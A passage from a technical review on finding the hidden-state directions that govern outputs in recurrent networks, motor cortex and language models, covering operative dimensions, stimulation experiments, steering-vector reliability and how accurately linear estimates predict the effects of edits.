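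For the columns, the search has a simple solution. If r is the vector of firing rates, removing the direction a changes the next state in proportion to aᵀWr. This is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that state, and zero when a is perpendicular to Wr. The operative column dimensions are therefore the directions in which the network's recurrent input is largest over the sampled states. This also ranks directions by size, but the ranking depends on the states the network visits, while the principal components of W do not.

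The researchers rebuilt W from increasing numbers of dimensions and counted how many it took to bring the error down to four times that of the full network. The counts for principal components come from one example network per task.

| Task | Principal components of W | Operative columns | Operative rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a context cue | 88 | 15 | 27 |
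| Producing a sine wave of a given frequency | 86 | 29 | 41 |

As the researchers restored principal components of W, the network's error changed in sudden jumps and sometimes rose. In one network, adding the 61st component caused wrong answers on trials that shared one correct answer, although it had noticeably altered the dynamics only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial. When the researchers restored operative dimensions instead, the error changed smoothly, but the first few dimensions often increased it. Those first few mostly support activity late in a trial, and the network could not get through the early part without the others.

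In the task with two signals, operative dimensions from trials in one context overlapped little with those from the other, and a network rebuilt from one set performed poorly in the other context. Dimensions from trials with one answer worked comparatively well for the other answer. Sampling random states instead of states on the network's trajectories also gave much worse dimensions. A small operative subspace is thus sufficient for particular activity in a particular task. Krause and colleagues note that their method uses only the original dynamics at the sampled states, not the correct output.

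Hawes and Nolan reached a different conclusion from a similar manipulation. They split the recurrent weights of their track-running network into modes, ordered by singular value. The first two modes closely matched the first two principal components of activity, and five modes were enough to earn more than 75% of the reward at familiar speeds. But the network needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. When the speeds were halved, even a network with 128 modes earned no reward on trials without a cue.

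The later modes appear to correct errors. The researchers changed the agent's speed for a single step, which introduced an error into the location estimate in the first two modes. The full network corrected the estimate on the next step, but a network reduced to two modes did not. Removing the connections from the later modes to either of the first two quickly reduced the reward to zero on trials without a cue. In a two-dimensional maze, 64 modes were enough for maximum reward, but the agent still took inefficient routes and its location was harder to decode. A coarse score such as reward can therefore hide the contribution of later modes.

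Krause and colleagues' results suggest one reason for caution about the figure of 224. Hawes and Nolan also ordered their modes by singular value, and in the integration task that ordering required 88 of 100 dimensions when 15 operative ones were enough. Choosing dimensions better might preserve the track-running network's accuracy with fewer of them, but choosing them based only on states at familiar speeds might omit the corrections that unfamiliar speeds require.

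### Evidence from motor cortex

Neuroscientists distinguished large activity from output-relevant activity before researchers tested the distinction in these networks. Motor cortex has many more neurons than there are muscles to control. If muscle activity is a weighted sum of neural activity, there must be directions in which neural activity can change without changing the sum. Neuroscientists call activity in these directions output-null. Schuessler and colleagues cite earlier work that reported such activity while animals prepared a movement, which could explain how the cortex can be active without moving the arm. Output-null activity can still lie in the output-relevant subspace, since preparatory activity can shape the movement that follows, just as coordinate 2 in the example shapes later values of coordinate 1.

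Two correlational analyses of recordings show varying degrees of alignment between the directions of largest activity and the output. Schuessler and colleagues estimated readouts of hand or finger velocity from monkeys' motor cortex and found that the correlations between readouts and activity were 0.04 to 0.07 in one set of recordings and 0.13 in two others. When monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which converts recorded activity directly into movement, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.23. Part of that difference arose because the experimenters usually chose interface readouts that lay within the leading components. In recordings from monkeys and a rat, Kumar and colleagues found that the subspaces easiest to regulate by feedback predicted behaviour better than principal components did.

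In the 2022 preprint *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated cortical neurons with light for 200 milliseconds while two monkeys reached for targets. The stimulation moved the recorded activity further than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaching. Much of this displacement lay within the 16 to 18 leading principal components, more than a random push would have produced. Yet the activity recovered quickly once the light went off, and the path and speed of the reaches did not change, although stimulating premotor cortex at the signal to move slightly delayed their start. This is the clearest biological evidence that a large push along high-variance directions can leave behaviour intact.

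Their explanation separates the high-variance subspace from a "task dynamics" subspace, in which activity determines how later activity unfolds. They built a linear model of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory neurons, confined the task dynamics to 1% of its dimensions, and fitted it to unstimulated trials. Inputs to the excitatory neurons briefly raised the activity of both types along a direction with high variance in normal activity, and inhibition then cancelled the rise. Only about a tenth of the length of a random push falls inside a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, so the modelled stimulation mostly missed the task dynamics subspace.

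In two other monkeys, electrical pulses sometimes deflected the hand. The pulses displaced the activity and often drew the states for different reaches closer together. Across 11 electrical sessions and one light-stimulation site in primary motor cortex, this contraction accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the hand's velocity changed. The length of the displacement did not predict the change in velocity.

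O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation disturbs reaching only to the extent that it changes activity within the task dynamics subspace. That claim is stronger than a correlation across 12 data points can support, particularly as the relationship was not significant in premotor cortex. The researchers also could not aim the stimulation in a chosen direction, so they did not directly compare pushes of equal size inside and outside the subspace. The stimulation may also have affected the arm through neurons that the probe did not record.

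### A model of learning new decoders

In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter can change the readout, called the decoder, and observe whether the animal learns to use the new one. Earlier experiments found that monkeys learned new decoders faster when the decoders lay within the leading principal components. But some decoders within those components were much harder to learn than others, and measures of variance and angle did not explain why.

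Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, studied this in artificial recurrent networks that steer a cursor and receive its position error as feedback. They gave trained networks 170 new decoders within the leading components and 135 outside them, then retrained only the input weights. They measured each decoder's overlap with the directions, typically ten, in which small feedback inputs could most easily move the state. The median overlap, as a fraction of that for an easy reference decoder, was 0.71 for decoders inside the leading components and 0.29 for those outside. The median learning speed was also twice as high for the decoders inside.

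In a regression, this overlap and the amount that learning changed the feedback-driven part of the dynamics together explained 52% of the variation in learning speed on held-out data. Regressions on variance or angles explained 19% to 26%. However, the change in dynamics is known only after learning, so the 52% does not measure how well someone could predict which decoders a network will learn.

A second experiment separates variance from controllability more cleanly. Gurnani and colleagues gave some networks a feedback controller with 4 output channels and others one with 12. In both groups, activity during the original task was similarly low-dimensional, and the outside decoders were similarly far from its leading components. The networks with 4 channels learned outside decoders less well than inside ones, while those with 12 learned both about equally well. The covariance of activity reflects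 the inputs a network received during the original task, while controllability covers all the activity its inputs could produce. The difficulty with outside decoders arose when networks learned through their inputs. When the researchers retrained the recurrent weights instead, the networks learned both kinds of decoder almost perfectly.

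## Does an estimate made in some contexts guide interventions in others?

An estimate can be accurate for the contexts it came from but guide interventions poorly in others. The operative dimensions that Krause and colleagues estimated in one context worked badly in the other, and Hawes and Nolan's track-running network needed more than twice as many components at unfamiliar speeds. Researchers can check for this by testing the subspace in held-out contexts, meaning inputs, time steps, task conditions or trained networks not used to estimate it. Few have done so for recurrent networks. In the most thorough test, on a small world model, a four-dimensional subspace also worked at nearby time steps and for combined edits. There is more evidence on steering language models, where a direction that works on average often has the opposite effect on individual prompts.

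### How an estimate can fit its data and fail elsewhere

The simplest reason an estimate fails in new contexts is that it was made from too few. Suppose a researcher collects 20 state differences in a 192-dimensional hidden state and keeps the four leading singular vectors. Even if the differences are pure noise, these four directions contain at least 20% of their total squared length, because there are at most 20 nonzero singular values and the squares of the four largest make up at least 4/20 of the sum of squares. The same directions contain only about 4/192, or 2%, of the squared length of new noise from the same source.

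Real activity has more structure than noise, but estimates from small samples can still be unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors by averaging the differences between hidden states for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely, while those from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. This agreement shows that the average is stable for one kind of example, but the vector may still fail on another kind.

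Choosing the rank and testing it on the same runs also inflates the result. If a researcher tries eight ranks and reports the smallest that passes, that rank may have passed by luck, and checking this requires fresh runs. Searching over directions inflates the result more because there are more of them to try. If 100 directions have no effect and the researcher tests each independently at the 5% level, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

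The same applies to a search over steering strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an exhaustive search as successful on a prompt if any of up to 45 strengths works. That is a reasonable measure of what a search can find, but succeeding at one strength fixed in advance is much harder.

Some errors go undetected when the data are split randomly into fitting and test sets. In the earlier example of a link that works only when a cue is present, suppose the cue occurs in 1% of contexts. A random test set of 100 contexts will then lack the cue 37% of the time, and the wrong estimate will pass. To find such a direction, the researcher has to deliberately choose test contexts that differ from the fitting contexts.

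### Kinds of held-out test

The table lists held-out tests roughly from weak to strong. A checkpoint is one trained copy of a network, with its own random seed and weights.

| New element | Problem the test can expose |
|---|---|
| Inputs of the same kind | A fit to noise or to a few unusual inputs |
| Time steps | Directions that matter only at the fitted step |
| Combinations of edits | Edits that work separately but not together |
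| Kinds of edit | A subspace that serves only one variable |
| Checkpoints | A result peculiar to one set of weights |

In each of these tests except the last, the researcher can either reuse the subspace unchanged or refit it by a frozen procedure, which computes new directions from data in the new context but keeps the rank, fitting method and pass criteria fixed. Refitting tests the procedure for finding directions rather than the original directions themselves. If refitting succeeds where reuse fails, the network has a suitable subspace in both contexts, but the two subspaces differ.

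It rarely makes sense to reuse a subspace estimated from one checkpoint in another. Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, leaves its behaviour unchanged but permutes the coordinates of every direction in the hidden state, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same numbering. A new checkpoint is therefore a strong test of the estimation procedure, but not of any particular subspace. Testing thousands of new inputs on one checkpoint still provides evidence about only one network.

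### Redirecting a world model with four directions

Liu and Chen applied most of these tests to their model of two moving discs. The model receives slightly noisy positions and velocities for the first five frames and again at the step where the researchers intervene, which is step 7 in the main experiment. At all other steps, it predicts the discs' motion itself.

To find the subspace, the researchers ran the model twice with the same history up to step 7. In the second run, they changed one velocity component of one disc in the observation at that step and recorded the resulting difference in the hidden state. They collected 1,024 such differences for each checkpoint and used a singular value decomposition to find the r leading directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. Like principal component analysis, this ranks directions by how far the state moves along them, not by their effect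 on the output.

The researchers also needed to know how far to move along each direction for a given request. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from 12 numbers to the r coefficients c. The 12 numbers are the four possible velocity changes and the discs' eight current positions and velocities. In the test, they added the correction Uc (which they call a patch) to the unedited hidden state:

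h → h + Uc

The model then ran for 12 steps with no observations and no further corrections. The map never received the hidden state that an edited observation would have produced. If it had, the test would have shown only that the subspace can hold the right answer, not that anyone can find that answer from the request.

A run passed if five errors all fell below thresholds fixed in advance. Three were the errors in the edited velocity, in derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, and over the 12 predicted steps. The other two measured changes to coordinates that the edit should have left alone and violations of the simulator's physics. Each checkpoint needed a coverage, or share of runs that passed, of at least 0.80 separately in runs without contact and in runs whose original course included a collision or other sudden change of velocity.

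On three development checkpoints, ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest to pass on at least two of them. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the true state difference projected onto the subspace, which removes any error in the map, rank 4 was again the smallest to pass. Ranks 1 and 2 therefore failed because the subspace was too small, not because the map's coefficients were poor.

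The researchers then froze the procedure and trained three new checkpoints. They fitted a new subspace and map for each checkpoint and tested both on 256 other runs of each type.

| Fresh checkpoint | Coverage without contact | Coverage with contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.914 | Passed |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.922 | Passed |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.973 | Failed without contact |

This met the rule of two passes out of three. The third checkpoint's coverage was 0.711, or 182 of 256 runs, and it needed 205 to pass. The shortfall is more than three standard errors, so an unlucky choice of runs probably doesn't explain it. When the researchers gave the fresh checkpoints the edited observation directly, coverage was never below 0.922. The third checkpoint could therefore follow the altered course, so the weakness must lie in its four-dimensional subspace or its map.

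Three checkpoints are too few to estimate how often the procedure works. If it worked on only half of all checkpoints, it would still meet the two-of-three rule half of the time.

Random corrections of equal length failed on all three fresh checkpoints. This alone is weak support, for the same reason as in the earlier 4-of-192 calculation. The controls that directed the correction at the wrong disc or time step are a stricter test because they use the same kind of correction, and they also behaved as the researchers required.

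### Other time steps and combined edits

Liu and Chen refitted the rank-4 subspace and map separately at each time step from 5 to 9, and two of the three fresh checkpoints passed at every step. They then applied the subspace and map from step 7 unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and again two of the three passed at every step.

The second result is stronger because it means the same directions and map work at several steps. However, the world model was trained on edits at all five of these steps, even though the estimate did not use them. The researchers did not test steps outside that range.

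For the combined edits, the researchers changed both velocity components of one disc at once. They had fitted the subspace and the map only to changes in a single component. The table gives the median coverage over three checkpoints, each tested on 101 held-out runs.

| Training of the world model | Edited observation | True difference projected onto the subspace | Correction from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
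| Original runs and single edits | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.901 |
| Original runs, single and combined edits | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The first row is the more demanding test because those networks had also never trained on a combined edit. Controls with no correction, a random correction, the wrong disc or the wrong combination of velocity changes did not reproduce the intended effect.

The map's linearity determines what this experiment tests. For a given starting state, its coefficients for a combined edit are

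c(x and y) = c(x) + c(y) − c(0)

where c(0) is its output when the request is zero. The subtraction is needed because each single correction already includes that constant part. The experiment therefore tests whether the network responds to two summed corrections as it would to a combined edit, and usually it does.

This is surprising because the network's own state changes do not add up as closely. In the networks trained only on single edits, the state change from a combined observation differed from the sum of the two single changes by about 62% of their average length. The researchers measured this after rescaling the state to vary equally in all directions. A correction can therefore lead to the right future without closely reproducing the hidden state the network would have reached by itself. The effect of the correction also soon spreads beyond the four directions.

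The combined requests were no larger overall than the single ones, so the test covers new combinations but not larger changes. The researchers also trained some networks only on unedited runs, but they did not test a rank-4 subspace in them. It is therefore unknown whether such a small subspace is sufficient because of training on edited runs.

### Position edits and the missing specificity

Liu and Chen also changed a disc's position instead of its velocity. In the three development checkpoints, they moved one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 at step 7 and compared the intended correction with several controls. The results were the same at all three sizes.

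| Test | Checkpoints that passed |
|---|---|
| Output criterion, intended correction | 3 of 3 |
| Output criterion, no correction | 3 of 3 |
| Output criterion, random correction of equal length | 3 of 3 |
| Specificity compared with the wrong disc | 0 of 3 |
| All specificity requirements | 0 of 3 |

The model met the output criterion in the first row even when the researchers did nothing, so meeting it after a position edit is no evidence that the correction moved the disc as intended. Liu and Chen therefore count the test as a failure, although it would look like a success without the controls.

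The thresholds for velocity edits suggest an explanation. Liu and Chen divide each error by a typical spread for that coordinate, which is between 0.56 and 0.69 for positions. If a model completely ignores a shift of 0.20, its error at step 7 is at most 0.36 on this scale. The velocity-edit threshold for the edited coordinate is 0.39 in runs without contact. If the same threshold applied to position edits, even the largest edit would be too small to distinguish a working correction from none. Liu and Chen do not list separate thresholds for position edits, so this explanation is likely but not established.

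Some of the runs with smaller velocity changes could have passed even if the model ignored the change. The researchers used changes of 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264. By the same calculation, in a run without contact, a model that ignored a change of 0.132 but otherwise predicted perfectly would have an error of about 0.18 to 0.20 over the next 12 steps, which is below the threshold of 0.287 and would pass. Ignoring a change of 0.264 would give an error of 0.35 to 0.40, which would fail.

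Random corrections do not settle this, since they can make a run fail that would have passed uncorrected. The share of runs that pass with no correction would be a better baseline for the coverage figures. The third checkpoint's 0.711 is especially hard to interpret without it.

Despite the failed test, the model may still have position information, and some other correction might move a disc. It is unclear whether the position corrections used the subspace from the velocity edits or one fitted to position changes, so the result cannot show whether the velocity subspace extends to a new kind of edit.

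### Steering language models on unseen prompts

Steering vectors raise the same question in a simpler form, because the estimate is a single direction. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early broad test on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour, such as sycophancy. For each set, they computed the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer at which to apply it, and tested it on the remaining 50%.

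The researchers measured how much steering changed the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The effect varied greatly between questions in the same set. In several sets, steering shifted the difference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

A first-order calculation shows how this can happen. If g(x) is the gradient of the score difference with respect to the hidden state on prompt x, then adding αv changes the difference by about

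α g(x)·v

The product g(x)·v can be positive on average over prompts and still be negative on many of them. Computing v as an average of state differences doesn't prevent this, because that calculation doesn't use the gradients.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where those were the options. The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and which letter worked better depended on the behaviour. Reporting only an average over a balanced test set would hide this dependence.

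To test different prompts, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They compared reuse with refitting by dividing the effect of a vector from the original prompts by the effect of one computed from the new prompts. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones too, but less well on average, especially in the larger of the two models. Reuse worked better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This limits the practical value of reuse, since people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

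Braun and colleagues repeated part of this work with one of the same models, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 sets of questions. The vectors shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of held-out questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of those in individual sets. They also computed vectors from seven styles of training prompt. All seven styles had a positive average effect and worked about equally well, but pairs of vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. A vector that works on held-out prompts may therefore be one of several different directions that would have worked, so its success does not identify it as the model's direction for the behaviour.

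Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours where the individual state differences in the training data pointed in similar directions, and where the states for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering direction. A researcher can check both properties before steering. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which uses the same model and sets of questions, argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation, but the thesis is not an independent replication.

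Evidence from free-form text is less encouraging. Fan and colleagues tried to make three small language models express 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting a persona, in response to 50 prompts. A language model judged 1.4 million responses, and human raters largely agreed with it on a sample of 600. Between 11% and 23% of attempts produced a response that expressed the concept and still answered the prompt, depending on the model and the method of computing the vector.

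These rates average over many strengths, including some far too weak or too strong, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. But the range of strengths that worked differed widely between concepts, and to a lesser extent between prompts, so a strength tuned in one context may fail in another.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares the hidden states for at most the first six steered tokens with the states the model computes for the same tokens without steering. They scored it with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each outcome and averages over the three outcomes, so a perfect score is 1. The scores show that the result of a held-out test depends on what the researchers hold out. For vectors made from average differences, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new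 pairings of familiar concepts and prompts, but about 0.72 on 30 concepts it had never seen.

The classifier identified excessive steering well but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful attempts as too weak. It needs the first few steered tokens, so it can avoid the need to generate a full response but cannot predict the outcome before steering begins.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

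A steering vector can change behaviours other than the intended one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether researchers can predict those changes without steering. They first measured the changes in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they steered about 50 behaviours one at a time and had another language model score the responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect.

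Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours in these models, although it is commonly used on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas side effects need not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, which no symmetric measure can predict correctly in both directions.

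Ong and colleagues replaced the comparison of vectors with a model of how a push travels through the network. Using only unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the hidden vector at a later layer from the one at the layer where they steer. They also fitted a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the score for behaviour j from the later layer. The forecast for the effect of steering along vᵢ on behaviour j is

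(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

This has the same structure as CAᵏδ, the output change in a linear system, with W corresponding to the dynamics A and the probe to the readout C. Unlike a Jacobian, W is estimated by regression on recorded activity, so it can fail to separate the effects of directions that vary together.

The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had set aside, and included only target behaviours that the probes could recognize well in unsteered text. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecasts had the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct in 50% to 58%.

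Ranking the effects was harder. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so measurement noise explains little of the forecasts' ranking error. The forecasts also don't give calibrated sizes for the effects. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other steering vectors was a more accurate way to find those that would change most, but it requires having already steered the model many times.

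Much of the error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the resulting state changes to the same probes, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.45. Predicting perfectly how a steering change propagates through the network would therefore improve these forecasts only modestly unless the probes also improved. A probe that recognizes a behaviour in ordinary text may respond to features that accompany the behaviour without causing it.

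The unsteered text came from the same six types of prompt as the steering experiments, so the test covered held-out behaviours but no new types of prompt. How well the forecasts work on other types is unknown. Where data from earlier interventions were available, copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector already tested worked better, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 for newly steered behaviours, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the forecasts from unsteered text.

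## How well does a linear estimate predict the size and course of an effect?

A linear estimate can rank the effects of small edits to a hidden state almost perfectly and still mispredict the effect of a large edit by more than that effect's actual size, as Chen and Liu found in one world model. Whether an estimate counts as accurate depends on whether the test measures the sign, ranking or size of the effects. For example, Ong and colleagues' forecasts for language models usually had the right sign but were much less accurate in ranking the effects.

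### Levels of agreement

Let p = Rδ be the predicted change in the stacked outputs, and let a be the change measured by editing the state and letting the network continue to run. In the first three rows of the table, pᵢ and aᵢ are single numbers, such as the predicted and measured effects of edit i on one output.

| Agreement in | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Share of edits for which pᵢ and aᵢ have the same sign | Any error in size |
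| Rank order | ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) | Any distortion that keeps the order |
| Size | b = Σpᵢaᵢ / Σpᵢ² | Errors that cancel across edits |
| Full trajectory | E = ‖a − p‖ / ‖a‖ | When the error occurs, and whether it lies in size or shape |

A high rate of sign agreement means little if most effects have the same sign, because always guessing that sign would also give a high rate. Spearman's correlation compares each edit's rank by predicted effect with its rank by measured effect. Pearson's correlation is slightly stricter because it equals 1 only when the relation is a straight line, but it would still equal 1 if every prediction were ten times too large.

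The slope b detects that kind of error, since it is 1 for a calibrated estimate and below 1 for one that overestimates effects. Because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in b, the experimenter should also report the mean absolute error and compare it with the size of a typical effect.

The normalized error E is the strictest of these measures, because it compares every output at every step. Predicting no change at all gives E = 1, so an estimate with E above 1 is worse than none. To separate errors of size from errors of shape, let s be the length of p divided by the length of a, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

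E² = 1 + s² − 2sc

A prediction with the right shape but twice the right size has E = 1, and so does one with the right size that points 60 degrees away from the measured change. Reporting s and c distinguishes these two errors, and computing E separately for each step shows at which steps the prediction fails.

Few tests report more than one level, but *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Its method uses a first-order estimate to choose edits that would make a Llama model refuse a harmful request. The paper compares predicted and actual changes on 200 test samples, separately for seven layers, using Pearson correlation, mean absolute error and sign agreement. The errors were largest in the earliest layer, where an edit must pass through the most nonlinear functions to reach the output. A linear estimate for a recurrent network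 is likely to be less accurate over a longer horizon for the same reason.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a network's output is tanh(2h), where the state h is a single number. The function tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at 1. At h = 0 the slope of the output is 2, so the linear prediction for any step from there is twice the size of the step.

| Step | Predicted change | Actual change | E | Slope after the step |
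|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.964 | 1.07 | 0.14 |

All four predictions have the right sign and are in the right order, so sign agreement is 100% and the rank correlation is 1. But the prediction for the largest step is more than twice the actual change, so predicting no change would have been slightly more accurate for that step.

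### Ranking small pushes in a world model

Chen and Liu call their version of the response matrix R a future-response operator. Write J(k) for the Jacobian of the update at step k, C(k) for that of the weighted readout, and Φ(k) = J(k−1)…J(0) for the product that carries a small push forward k steps. The operator stacks eight blocks, each with 8 rows and 192 columns:

R = C(1)Φ(1) stacked on C(2)Φ(2), …, C(8)Φ(8)

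This gives a 64-by-192 matrix. Its product with its own transpose is

RᵀR = Σ Φ(k)ᵀC(k)ᵀC(k)Φ(k), summed over k = 1 to 8

In a linear system, Φ(k) is Aᵏ and C(k) is C, so RᵀR is the finite-horizon observability Gramian without the term for the immediate output. In the world model, RᵀR is the corresponding Gramian of the network linearized along one run.

The researchers tested R by making a pair of opposite pushes along each of 52 directions. Each push was a tenth as long as the correction that redirects a disc. For each direction, they compared the length of the predicted output change with the average length measured over the two pushes.

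| Directions | Number |
|---|---|
| Largest effect according to R | 4 |
| No effect according to R | 4 |
| Most amplified in the hidden state over eight steps | 4 |
| Largest effect on the immediate output | 4 |
| The subspace for velocity edits | 4 |
| Random, after removing the part inside R's leading directions | 32 |

They did this for 32 runs in each of three checkpoints, starting once from the corrected state and once from the state the network reaches when it receives the edited observation. They also separated runs without contact from runs in which the edit changes a later collision. The median rank correlations in the resulting 12 groups were between 0.9994 and 0.9999. Swapping seven pairs of neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking of 52 would give roughly the lowest of these values.

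Part of that disagreement may be unavoidable, because four directions have a predicted effect of zero and their order depends on rounding. Putting just those four in random order would lower the correlation to about 0.9996 on average.

The pass mark of 0.70 was low. If the 32 random directions filled one block of the ranking, and R ordered them no better than chance but ordered the other 20 correctly, the correlation would still be about 0.77. The measured values are far higher, so R must also have ordered the random directions well, which is harder because their effects are probably much more alike.

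The test doesn't show how well R would rank arbitrary new directions. Sixteen of the tested directions came from derivatives of the network, eight of them from R itself, and the random ones excluded the directions to which R assigns the largest effects. The test also didn't examine calibration, so R could have been wrong by the same factor for every direction. It compared only lengths, so a push that moved the wrong disc by the right amount would count as a success.

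Averaging over opposite pushes also removes much of the error caused by curvature. If an output were h + h², pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 from h = 0 would change it by 0.11 and −0.09. The linear prediction is off by about 10% each time, but the average size of the two changes is exactly the predicted 0.10.

### Predicting the full correction

Chen and Liu tested size and trajectory on the full correction. They computed R at the original state, multiplied it by the correction, and compared the result with the actual change in the 64 outputs. They also measured how R itself changed along the straight line from the original state to the corrected one. If R(0), R(½) and R(1) are the matrices at the start, middle and end of that line, the midpoint deviation is

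M = ‖R(½) − ½(R(0) + R(1))‖ / ‖R(1) − R(0)‖

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. M is zero if R changes at a constant rate along the line. It says nothing about how much R changes, because it divides by the total change. The table gives medians over 64 runs.

| Checkpoint | E, no contact | E, contact changes | M, no contact | M, contact changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
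| A | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The linear prediction was never accurate at this size, and in one group it was worse than predicting no change. It did worst where the edit altered a later collision, probably because a derivative taken along the original course describes only small departures from that course. If the discs miss each other by a wide margin on the original course, the derivative contains no information about what would happen if they collided.

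Chen and Liu counted a checkpoint's response as changing along the path only if the medians of E and M were above 0.10 in both kinds of run. Checkpoint C narrowly missed this criterion, with an M of 0.08, so they count the result as holding in two of the three checkpoints. But the single linear prediction failed in all three.

The contrast between these errors and the near-perfect rankings can't be attributed entirely to the size of the edit, because the two tests also used different starting states, directions and measures of agreement. In the tanh example, the rank correlation remains 1 at steps where E exceeds 1, so R might have ranked full-size edits well too. For runs without contact, a rough extrapolation suggests that a correction a tenth of the size would have an E of about 0.02 to 0.04, since E grows in proportion to the size of a small edit when curvature is the main source of error.

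### Following an edit through time

R predicts outputs, but the same Jacobians also predict where an edit goes in the hidden state. Let δ(k) be the difference between the edited and original states k steps after the edit. Expanding the update around the original run gives

δ(k+1) = J(k)δ(k) + r(k)

where r(k) collects everything beyond first order. Dropping r(k) and repeating the step gives the linear prediction Φ(k)δ(0), called the transported edit.

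The error of this prediction, e(k) = δ(k) − Φ(k)δ(0), starts at zero and follows e(k+1) = J(k)e(k) + r(k). The Jacobians that carry the edit forward therefore also carry forward the error r(k) made at each step, and can amplify it. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) contains a theorem of this form about training, which is also a repeated nonlinear update. For networks whose units switch abruptly between linear pieces, the theorem distinguishes error caused by smooth curvature from error caused by an edit switching a unit to another piece.

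A whole subspace can be transported in the same way. If the columns of U span the subspace where the edit enters, the columns of Φ(k)U span its transported image at step k. Let Q(k) be a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors that span this image. Two fractions then describe where the edit is:

fixed share = ‖UUᵀδ(k)‖² / ‖δ(k)‖²

transported share = ‖Q(k)Q(k)ᵀδ(k)‖² / ‖δ(k)‖²

An edit can leave its original subspace even in a linear system, so leaving it is not a sign of nonlinearity. In the three-coordinate example from the first section, a push on coordinate 2 becomes (0.5, 0.8, 0) after one step, because coordinate 2 feeds coordinate 1. The share of its squared length still in coordinate 2 is 72% after one step, 36% after two, 18% after three and 4% after six. The transported share stays at 100% because the linear prediction is exact, so a transported share below 100% is a sign of nonlinearity.

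In the world model, the edit moved much faster. Chen and Liu tracked the four-dimensional correction in three checkpoints and took the median over 1,024 runs for each checkpoint.

| Steps after the edit | Fixed share | Transported share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

For a random vector the fixed share would be about 2%, so in some checkpoints the edit kept almost none of its original orientation after one step. The transported subspace contained most of the edit, but its share is measured in squared length. When the share is 87%, the part outside the subspace is still 36% as long as the edit.

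The researchers had fitted the subspace to these same runs, but the transported share was also high on held-out runs, with medians of 90.7% to 98.7% in nine checkpoints. A further control would be to transport four random directions, because after 12 steps even a poorly chosen subspace might contain much of the edit. Repeated multiplication by Jacobians tends to turn all pushes towards the directions that grow fastest or decay slowest.

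### Restarting from the predicted state

A small error in the hidden state might still matter greatly for the output, so Chen and Liu also tested whether the transported edit works. At each of the first ten steps after the edit, they took the state of the original run, added the transported edit and let the network continue to step 12. They compared the remaining predictions with those of a network that had received the edited observation. If e is the root-mean-square difference from those predictions, then

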